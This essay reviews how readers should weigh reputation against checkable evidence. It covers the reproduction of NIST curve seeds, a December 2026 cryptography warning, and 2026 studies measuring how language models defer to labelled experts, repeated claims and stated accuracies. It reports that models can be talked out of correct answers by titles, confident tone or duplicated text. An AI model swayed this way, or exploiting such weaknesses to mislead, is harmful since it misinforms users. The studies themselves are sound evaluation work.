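P-256, one of the standard curves, uses the 1,842nd seed produced by starting from 871696354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda used his own program to recover the seeds of the other main curves from other times in 1997 and 1998.

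Coincidence can't explain the match. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even with 10,000 seeds for each second, the procedure could produce only about 6 × 10¹¹ of the roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte strings. It reproduces several of the seeds, although the chance that it would produce a particular unrelated seed is less than one in 10³⁶.

Anyone who can write a short program can therefore confirm where the seeds came from without trusting Anthropic, Valsorda or the NSA. They will also learn that Solinas, the best-placed witness, remembered the method wrongly. But they can't tell from the seeds how much of the work Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did, and for that they depend on Anthropic's account. Anthropic credits Claude in its title, while Valsorda names ten people.

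### What the seeds show about a backdoor

Knowing the procedure lets us estimate how much the NSA could have manipulated the result. Valsorda assumes that the agency could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each. That gives 63 million × 16, or about a billion choices, which is 30 bits of freedom because a billion is about 2³⁰. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness, but it needed 70 bits, or about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as many choices as the NSA would have had.

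The figure of 16 is generous because part of the procedure remains unexplained. The procedure produces about twice as many suitable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions. Even if the starting number was never a real time and the NSA could choose any value drand48 accepts, it would have had 2³² starting numbers and 16 seeds from each, which is still only 36 bits of choice.

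The reproduction therefore rules out Bernstein and Lange's technique. Cook goes further and writes that Anthropic showed the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor". This is very likely true, but regenerating the seeds doesn't prove it. If at least one curve in a billion or so had a weakness that only the agency understood, the agency could have found a weak curve with a billion choices. Valsorda cites an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that such a weakness is unlikely to have escaped researchers for so long. That argument depends on how good those researchers are, which nobody can check by running code.

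### A warning without evidence

Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers.

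Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies described the weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics that had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

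Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break them completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. Without those details, people online spread rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Readers can't examine the discoveries to judge those rumours, so they have to consider who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain.

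Both companies benefit if people believe their models can do what human cryptographers could not, which makes "we found something" less convincing. They also argued in the statement against slowing legitimate research, which gives them a reason to play down the danger and makes "it is no immediate threat" less convincing too. An official who wanted to prevent panic would have a similar reason to reassure the public. If officials would deny an immediate threat half the time, their denial would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.

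The companies' plans are better evidence than their reassurances because plans cost money. The companies had expected to finish their own switch to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. This suggests they take the weaknesses seriously, although both had intended to switch anyway.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, however, has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not identify the affected algorithms and said the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

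How much his confirmation adds depends on what the agency did with the information, which Martin doesn't report. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the weaknesses are real and treats the companies' announcement as a report from the source with r = 0.8. Her odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If British cryptographers worked through the mathematics themselves and are equally reliable, their confirmation multiplies the odds by another 9, raising her probability to 99%. If they repeated what the Americans told them, it adds nothing, like the agreement of Goldman's disciple. If she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, her probability should be about 94%.

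### Whether the companies could have shown more

People can sometimes show that a method works while keeping it secret. Someone who publishes the two prime factors of a large challenge number shows that she can factor it without revealing how. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about earlier discoveries by Anthropic, distinguishes two attacks by how easy they were to check. An attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, ran in a few hours, and anyone given the code could confirm that it recovered keys and signed messages of their choosing. An improved attack on the cipher AES was harder to check because the speedup was more subtle. A Lean proof can help in such cases, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

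If the December weaknesses allow an attack like the one on HAWK, the companies could forge signatures on messages sent by outsiders. This would prove that the attack works without revealing the code, but other attackers would also learn which scheme to study. If the weaknesses only shorten a calculation that would still take impossibly long, the companies could not demonstrate an attack at full scale. The lack of a demonstration therefore doesn't show whether the weaknesses are serious or minor.

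| | What can be checked | By whom | Cost | What is left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a formal proof of the main theorem | That the theorem follows from Lean's axioms | Anyone who can compile the code, plus a Lean expert to read the statement | Computing time, and more reading if the definitions are long | The kernel and the definitions |
| Papers without one | The written argument | Specialists in the field | Often days of expert reading | The model's record, for any step nobody has checked |
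| Elliptic-curve seeds | That the procedure regenerates the seeds | Any competent programmer | A short program | That no common weakness has escaped researchers, and Anthropic's account of Claude's role |
| December statement | Nothing about the weaknesses themselves | Only the companies and governments with access | Not open to the public | That the weaknesses exist, and how serious they are |

OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a claim that anyone can check and another that no outsider can. A reader who trusts the first may reasonably extend some of that trust to the second. If Anthropic's researchers could trace the seeds and OpenAI's model could prove hundreds of theorems, it is easier to believe that they could find a flaw in a cipher. But these successes are evidence of competence, and they give little reason to think that either company would be candid about a danger when doing so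 could bring restrictions on its research.

The December statement also bears on the seeds. Koblitz and Menezes's argument against a backdoor relies on researchers having studied the curves for decades without finding a weakness. If the companies are right, human researchers had missed weaknesses in other widely used cryptography, or perhaps in this kind. A reader who believes the companies should be slightly less sure that the NSA knew of no weakness in 1997, but this gives her no reason to doubt that P-256's seed came from a clock reading on 16 August of that year.

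## Whether AI models use reputation when nothing can be checked

On all three views, reputation should count when a reader has nothing to check, as with the December statement on encryption. Even Yudkowsky has Arthur believe the geologist over the teenager while neither has given a reason. An AI model with only an assertion to go on should give more weight to the source with the better record. In experiments published in 2026, some models always did this and others never did.

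### Two observers who disagree

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios about simple facts, such as whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. In the central test, two observers disagree. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. The researchers swapped the two track records and changed nothing else. In a separate request, they asked which observer had been right more often. The model never saw its answer to one question while answering the other.

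They measured how much the swap changed the share of scenarios in which a model sided with the second observer. A change of 100 points means the model always sided with whoever had the better record, and 0 means the records made no overall difference. The table covers the 300 most closely matched scenarios and the eight of 13 models that nearly always recognised the better record.

| Model | Identified the better observer | Change in choices after the swap |
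|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

A model can therefore know which observer is more reliable without acting on it. If the two reports were the only evidence, and the records reflected the observers' true accuracy, the better observer would be right in 875 of every 1,000 disagreements, while a model that ignored the records would be right in about 500.

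The scenarios are ambiguous because they also include a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00, and the later evidence shows only part of the binder's label. A model could reasonably stick with the morning record regardless of who contradicts it, so Zhang and colleagues do not treat any answer as correct. They also ran the Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched off but left the commercial models on their providers' settings, which may explain some of the differences between the two groups. Picking the better of two unequal records is also an easy test. Qwen3.5-27B almost never failed it, but it recalled both observers' exact scores only 54.5% of the time and never recognised when the two records were equal.

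Some models responded to other features of the scenarios instead. Changing the order of the paragraphs, which has no bearing on where the binder is, moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points. For GPT-5.4, track records had little effect, but its choices moved by 75 points when a second messenger brought a separate observation instead of passing on the first one. This matches Goldman's distinction between a second expert and a guru's disciple.

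### Reminding a model to weigh its sources

Zhang and colleagues then tried to get three Qwen models to use the records. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Presenting the same facts as a ledger made no clear further difference. The researchers then added a general instruction to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. This raised the effect to 64 and 65 points.

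The two larger models could therefore use track records but mostly didn't until someone told them to. Because the principle explicitly mentions reliability, this result doesn't show whether they can work out for themselves when a record matters. In Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of the swap stayed below 1 point even with the principle, although the principle made the model more sensitive to whether reports were independent. Qwen3.8-27B was not part of this experiment. In a separate test, the researchers added the exact scores to the prompt, which raised the effect of the swap to more than 20 points in the other two 27B models, but Qwen3.8-27B's choices still didn't respond to the swap.

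In another condition, the prompt included a trusted verification of where the binder was at 14:00. Eleven of the 13 models then gave the right answer 96 to 100% of the time. The two smallest Qwen models mostly failed to give usable answers. In the experiment with the added principle, all three models scored 100% in this condition under every version of the prompt.

The verification states the answer outright and the prompt describes it as trusted, so the model only has to read it and believe it, as it would with testimony from a perfect source. The model does no arithmetic, runs no code and has no opportunity to catch a mistake. A model that believed anything labelled "trusted verification" would score 100%, and would still believe it if the label were false. A high score therefore doesn't show that models move from reputation to evidence once a check has settled the matter.

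### Reputations the model has to know

The observers' records were in the prompt, but an assistant that searches the web usually has to judge a website from what it already knows. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news outlets that varied in both reliability and popularity. A model first answers a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then tell it that a certain outlet gave a different figure and ask what it thinks now. They make up this figure by multiplying the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, so the claim's accuracy doesn't depend on the outlet's reliability.

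Source discernment is the rank correlation between the outlet's reliability and how far the model revises its answer. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Truth discernment is the correlation between the size of the revision and how much closer to the truth the claim is than the model's first answer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Suppose the true value is 40, the model's estimate is 30 and the outlet's figure is 80. The model's error is 10 and the outlet's is 40, so the improvement is 10 − 40 = −30, and the model should barely change its estimate.

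Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, source discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, while truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. The correlation for popularity (0.07) was about twice that for reliability (0.03), but both were tiny.

The way Ashkinaze and colleagues measure revisions may account for part of this. They use each question's own units, so a revision to a country's population will be much larger than a revision to the number of legs on a spider, whichever outlet is cited. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing trials with the same question and the same distortion. It still shows that models neglect reliability, since they revised their answers more for the more reliable outlet only 51 to 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

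Models might neglect reliability because they don't know which outlets are reliable or because they don't use what they know. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet before revising their answers, and to revise more for better outlets. The models' ratings correlated with the published ratings at 0.41. Their revisions correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, but with the published ratings at only 0.09. Both explanations are partly right, since the models misjudged many outlets and followed their own judgments only loosely.

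Asking models for a rating first improved source discernment. Telling them to treat the task as a Bayesian update also improved it, but they then revised too much and abandoned more correct answers. Asking them to consider whether their first answer was right helped them keep correct answers, and asking them to think step by step improved truth discernment.

The models had only the user's word for what the outlet had said, which might explain their answers. The researchers therefore told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the outlet's figure, and the results were similar.

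These models are old for late 2026. The newest full-size one from OpenAI was GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the models tested, larger and newer ones had better truth discernment but no better source discernment. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score with the two observers suggests that this may have changed, but the prompt in that test supplied the track records. A model could use those records correctly and still fail to distinguish reliable local newspapers from unreliable ones.

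### Official sources and repeated claims

Assistants also encounter sources they know only by type. To test how models treat such sources, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one detail about a fictional person, building or company, and measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

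That is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else, but it was easy to overturn. When a social media user's table appeared twice, the models came to prefer it to the government's, shifting by an average of 30 points. Two identical tables from different users produced a similar shift of 34 points, but a single table naming both users at the top produced a shift of only 6. The models responded far more to repeated text than to an additional source, so anyone who can post a claim twice has a chance of overriding a better source.

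Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with and without the extra copy. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

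The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models gave the same preference as in their answers about the tables, but more strongly. In 38, they named one type of source as more credible but had favored the other when the tables conflicted. A developer who wants to know which sources a model favors should therefore test it on conflicting claims as well as ask it about the sources. When "Can't be answered" was an option, most of the models seldom chose it, although nothing in the tables could show which one was right.

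### Sources described as right 90% of the time, or never

A prompt can also state a source's accuracy as a number. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages. They then repeated each question, adding that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen one of the wrong options. The table shows how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to the source's answer.

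| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching to the source's answer is sometimes the right choice. If a model has no view about which of the other options is most likely, and the source's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, the model should adopt the source's answer whenever the source is more likely to be right than the model is. The models answered about half of the questions correctly without help, so they often had good reason to follow a 90% source and rarely had any to follow a 20% source. Gemma came closest to this pattern. Qwen3-32B gave up about a quarter of its correct answers whatever the percentage, and GPT-5.4 hardly reacted to the percentage or to the observers' records.

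The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and some of their first answers were probably lucky guesses. Ravikiran and Vohra also didn't report how often models would have switched to the same wrong option without any source, so the smallest percentages may be noise. A bare label had a large effect. Models switched 41.1% of the time when the sentence said that "a subject expert" had chosen the option, and 12.5% of the time when it said "most people who saw this question" had. Neither label came with an argument, whereas a model that sees an expert's name on a proof can also read the proof.

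In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested how two small reasoning models respond to predictors with stated accuracies as low as zero. They told the models which option the predictor had picked, that it was right with probability r, and that it otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. Under Bayes' rule, the prediction should multiply the odds on that option by 3r ÷ (1 − r). The table compares this multiplier with the prediction's average effect on each model.

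| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 0 | × 7 | × 6 |
| 25% | × 1 | × 15 | × 5 |
| 50% | × 3 | × 18 | × 5 |
| 75% | × 9 | × 27 | × 5 |
| 95% | × 57 | × 54 | × 7 |

If a predictor is never right, the option it predicts must be wrong. Yet Qwen chose the predicted option 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, up from 49% for both without a prediction. Qwen's response to a predictor that is right 95% of the time was about right, so its error was following bad predictors nearly as often as good ones. Gemma's choices barely differed between good and bad predictors.

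In another test, the researchers added a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to the prompt. This multiplied the odds of choosing X by about 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma. Crediting the suggestion to a professor instead multiplied the odds by about 47 and 31. These models therefore used reputation, since the professor's multipliers were roughly four times the dog's. But most of the dog's influence must come from a general tendency to choose whatever answer the prompt mentions. Even crediting the suggestion to a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" made X slightly more likely.

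When a professor said that the answer was *not* X, both models moved away from X. This shows that they could reject an option, but they failed to infer that they should when a source was described as "never right". Guo and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task to see how this habit might develop. When they rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, it learned to follow both, though it gave more weight to the informative one. The language models they tested have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may reason better about a source that is always wrong.

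### How far a good record should carry

A model that uses reputation well also has to judge where it applies, since a carpenter's skill with wood is little evidence of her knowledge of neurosurgery. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested six models with a story about two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of other local events, some natural and some spiritual. For example, the possible explanations for a summer fever were the goat pens and spirits of the burial ground.

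All six models trusted the better forecaster's new river forecasts more, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Five also trusted his natural explanations more, by 18 to 30 points, but his spiritual explanations by at most 6 points. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, recalled the forecasters' records fairly well and usually chose to consult the better one, but trusted his natural explanations only 3 points more.

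In four of the five models, the gap between natural and spiritual claims more likely arose because they saw river forecasting as irrelevant to spirits, which is reasonable, than because they found spiritual claims implausible to begin with. Low initial credence may have limited the effect of a good record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, gave spiritual claims about 5% when nobody endorsed them. But if an 18-in-20 record applied fully to such claims, it would multiply the odds by 9 and raise 5% to about 32%, and the better record made no difference to Sonnet. Guan also asked the models to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist. They then found the spiritual claims much more plausible, but the gap disappeared only in Qwen3.5-27B.

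All six models gave the better forecaster's record 5 to 18 points less weight on natural explanations when he said that a river spirit, rather than a marked post in the water, guided him. His forecasts were just as accurate, but crediting a spirit is some evidence that he is a poor judge of causes. Only Sonnet, when it answered as a villager, trusted him more about spirits as a result.

Guan found a less sensible pattern with meaningless statements. In an earlier study, people had rated vague New Age statements as more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. Models usually preferred the spiritual leader, but switched to the scientist when Guan rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary. Since neither version means anything, the models seem to have been matching the speaker to the style of the sentence. But Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other wording might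 give different results.

### Why ignoring sources is not screening off

The source gap is the difference in how often a model accepts the same claim when only the source's reputation changes. A model that has learned to rely on evidence should have a source gap close to zero after a completed check, but a model that never considers who is speaking can have one too. Qwen3.8-27B did not respond to reputation even before anything had been checked, when the observers' records were among the best evidence it had.

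Whether evidence screens off a source's reputation depends on what the receiver has learned. Ignoring the source doesn't check its claim and discards information, just as ignoring a barometer discards information about the air pressure.

An assistant trained to disregard sources couldn't be fooled by false credentials, and it would treat a true proof from a stranger exactly as it treats one from a famous mathematician. But if a user asked it about the December encryption warning, it would give Britain's National Cyber Security Centre no more weight than an anonymous forum post. A test for screening off therefore has to measure the source gap before and after a check, and look for a gap that starts large and then shrinks. GPT-6 Sol shows a large gap before any check. The binder scenarios can't show whether a check would shrink it, because they included nothing the model could check.

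## Whether AI models judge the evidence in front of them or its source

In the binder scenarios, a model had only other people's reports. An assistant often has more, such as the contract, the abstract or the statistics themselves. It can still fail by letting the source's name sway its verdict, or by giving the same verdict whether the evidence is sound or unsound. The source gap measures the effect of the name. The validity gap is the difference in acceptance between sound and unsound evidence from the same source. A model that has checked the evidence should have a small source gap and a large validity gap.

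### A specialist who always disagrees

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tests the effect of an expert title separately from the effect of being contradicted. The researchers gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, nearly all with an excerpt that should settle the answer. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider in three separate requests. The first mentioned no other opinion, the second reported that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and the third added that this assistant specialised in the field. The other assistant never gave a reason.

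Disagreement from the specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models, by between 1.9 points (Mistral-7B) and 16.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4). The specialist label accounted for only part of the drop. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when the unlabelled assistant contradicted it and 16.9% when the specialist did. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 22.0% and 23.3%, so most of its drop came from the contradiction itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned slightly fewer right answers when the specialist contradicted it than when the unlabelled assistant did.

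Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have assumed that an assistant with no description was competent. On a smaller set of questions, it changed its answer 19.3% of the time when the assistant had no description, 21.9% when the assistant was described as a specialist, and 8.1% when the assistant was described as having "no special expertise".

### When changing an answer pays

A change of mind can correct a mistake or create one. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model abandons, and b the share of wrong answers that it corrects. On a yes-or-no question:

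change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

So revision helps only if b ÷ h is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). A model that starts out 90% right has nine right answers for every wrong one, so it gains only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. GPT-4o-mini got 870 of every 1,000 questions right at first. It then abandoned 147 of those answers and corrected 37 of the 130 wrong ones, so it ended up with 110 fewer right answers.

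The table shows what happened when the specialist disagreed. The last four models are newer and answered only 250 questions, with a slightly different prompt.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
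| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

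Only Claude Opus 4.8 beat the break-even ratio, by one question, with four corrections and three new mistakes. It did both at the same rates when the request to reconsider mentioned no other opinion, so it seems to have ignored the specialist. That is defensible when the specialist gives no reason and the model can read the excerpt itself.

### The same argument under two labels

Tang and Lin's cleanest test included an argument from the second assistant. GPT-4o-mini wrote a two-sentence argument for each possible answer, based on the excerpt. In separate requests, Tang and Lin then attributed the same argument to either an unlabelled assistant or a specialist, changing nothing else in the prompt.

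The specialist label made models go against their original answer more often, by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also fell by 4.8 points, so on balance the label only produced mistakes. The four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 at 2.4 points, showed smaller effects of 1.2 to 2.4 points. None of these effects is convincing alone, but together they average 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 3.3.

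The argument's correctness made more difference than the label. When the specialist argued for the correct answer, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it 58% of the time, compared with 25% when the specialist argued for the wrong one. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 22% and 5%. These differences probably overstate the effect of correctness, because every correct argument concerned a question that the model had first got wrong, and it may have been less sure of those answers. There were also only 21 to 33 such questions per model.

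Even a model that prefers good arguments can lose accuracy, because it has so many more right answers to lose. Compared with its first answers, Claude Opus 4.8 switched to about 11 wrong answers and 6 right ones once the specialist gave reasons. That is a ratio of 4.4, well below the 8.2 it needed. (Tang and Lin had collected the first answers two months earlier, so a few might have changed anyway.)

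The researchers also told models to revise an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the specialist gave no reason, this instruction reduced the number of right answers abandoned by three models from 171 to 76. When the specialist gave an argument, the instruction clearly helped only Claude Sonnet 4, which abandoned 20% of its right answers instead of 25%.

### Experts, friends and other AIs

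Human experts also sway models more than other AIs do. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that a group of friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The groups were right half the time. On questions about a passage in the prompt, the models followed nine experts who gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time, and nine language models who did so 16.0% of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

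In another experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their original answers, but when they did on the passage questions, they sided with a human expert 91% of the time and with a friend 40%.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested whether a source's influence on a model rises with the source's rank. They told 11 small open models, for example, that a first-year medical student or a board-certified physician thought the answer to an exam question was B. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right on its own. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when the student gave a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when the physician did, and it rose by 38.1 points when the physician gave the right answer.

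The models kept to their own answers least often in algebra, even though claims there are easiest to check. But the researchers read each model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, so the models could not work through the problems and had no calculations to support their answers. Without a hint, they got only 18% to 36% of the algebra questions right.

### Whether deferring is a mistake

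A model can be right to change its judgment when the evidence stays the same and only the source label changes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, an expert is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the model will be right and the expert wrong on 45, and the reverse will be true on 95. When they disagree, the model is therefore right only 32% of the time. If it can't tell which disagreements those are, it should switch to the expert's answer every time.

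Tang and Lin accept that a label can rationally change a reader's mind if it carries information about reliability. However, their specialist contradicted every answer, so it was right only when the model was wrong, which was about 13% of the time for GPT-4o-mini. This information wasn't available to the model. Suppose that a model that is right 90% of the time met the genuine expert instead and revised its answers at GPT-4o-mini's rates. In the 140 disagreements, it would abandon about 8 right answers and correct about 27 wrong ones. Its score would rise by 2 points, whereas revising at those rates lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 11. Switching to the expert's answer every time would raise the score by 5 points.

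The DeepSeek model's deference to the physician looks reasonable for the same reason. It scored about 92% when she endorsed the right answer and 19% when she endorsed a wrong one. If she were right 90% of the time, it would average about 85%, compared with 54% on its own. Its score would improve with input from any physician who is right more than about 48% of the time.

As the example of the woman and her adviser showed, the case for deferring to the expert doesn't require the model's errors to be independent of the expert's. If the two shared 25 mistakes, the model would be right in only 25 of 100 disagreements.

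Shared evidence weakens the case for deferring to an expert. Experts usually do better because they know more, but that advantage disappears when the model and the expert can both read an excerpt that settles the question. Suppose that both are right 99% of the time on 800 clear questions. On another 200, where the excerpt is vague, the model is right 54% of the time and the expert 79%. Overall, the model is right 90% of the time and the expert 95%. But when they disagree about a clear question, each is equally likely to be right. The expert's credentials matter only for the vague questions, where the model is right in about 24% of disagreements.

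If the model's answer passes the strong check from the earlier examples, with its likelihood ratio of 990, the odds that it is right in a disagreement rise from 45 to 95 (32%) to about 469 to 1 (99.8%). Without the disagreement, they would have been 8,910 to 1 (99.99%). The expert's opposition therefore lowers the probability that the model is right by only about a fifth of a percentage point, so a source gap of several points would be an error. The 32% figure applies when a model has only the general accuracy rates for itself and the expert. Although Tang and Lin's models had read the excerpt, they were closer to that position, because they still got 10% to 17% of the questions wrong.

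Some effects of source labels are hard to defend even when the model can't check the evidence. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes attempts to talk one model out of correct answers using notes signed by another participant, by a professor of the subject, or by the organiser of the session. Compared with the participant's signature, the professor's or organiser's raised the error rate by about 10 points when the note gave no reason and by about 25 when it gave a false one. The difference between the professor and the organiser was under two points, although a professor should know far more about the subject. A confident tone, which anyone can adopt, raised the error rate by 16 points when the note gave no reason and by 27 when it gave a false one.

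Labels can also affect judgments that should not depend on the source, such as how strong an argument is. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that models' ratings of an argument's strength depend partly on how well it fits the views they expect from the named source. One example is a national-security argument attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK. A reader may reasonably doubt that CODEPINK wrote it, but this has no bearing on whether the argument is good.

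However, a stated source that affects a model's ratings doesn't always affect its decisions. In one comparison in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), changing the stated author of an identical answer moved its reliability rating by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale. In another, the model corrected every wrong answer, whichever of the two source labels it carried.

### Impossible statistics in a workplace thread

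A model that ignored its sources' names could still accept bad evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this by adding an AI assistant to a workplace message thread and asking it to estimate a number. In one scenario, an investment team wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps. A senior partner guesses 45%, a bank's research gives 48%, and a contact at another company reports 45%. The team's own analyst says 75%.

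The researchers changed how the analyst presented this figure. In some versions she gives only the number. In others she adds a plausible method, based on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts, with or without statistics. The valid statistics include a 95% confidence interval, a measure of the estimate's precision, of 72% to 78%. The impossible version narrows it to between 74.97% and 75.03%. The standard formula shows why this can't be right:

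margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

With 2,400 accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. A margin of 0.03 points would take about eight million accounts.

The other two scenarios have subtler flaws. In a marketing experiment, an advertisement runs in seven of 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to choose those seven, so the p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce the result, can't fall below 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003. In the impossible version, the reported p-value is 0.00003. In a disease forecast, the analyst claims a correlation of 0.97 between measurements, but they are too noisy for the correlation to exceed about 0.75.

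Pradhan and Goley measured how far the analyst pulled the model away from everyone else:

pull = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the others)

The other three sources average 46%, so if the model answers 60%, the pull is 14 ÷ 29, or about 0.48. Across six models and more than a million trials, valid statistics increased the analyst's pull beyond the level reached with her method alone. Impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much.

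The models mostly weren't fooled by jargon. When the analyst described an unsuitable method in technical terms, she had little more influence than when she gave only a number. Signs of seniority and conflicts of interest had almost no effect. Stating the partner's rank changed the pull by less than 0.001 on average and hinting at a conflict changed it by 0.02, while a plausible method with valid statistics added 0.45. But the hints about conflicts were subtle, and many people would also miss one such as "Same model I built when I sourced them".

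### Flaws that models can find on their own

The researchers then showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to act as a statistical reviewer. The models criticised every claim, valid or not, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. Every model identified the flaw in the retention interval at least 95% of the time, but none identified the flaw in the marketing p-value more than 23% of the time. Five models usually identified the problem with the disease correlation, while GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time.

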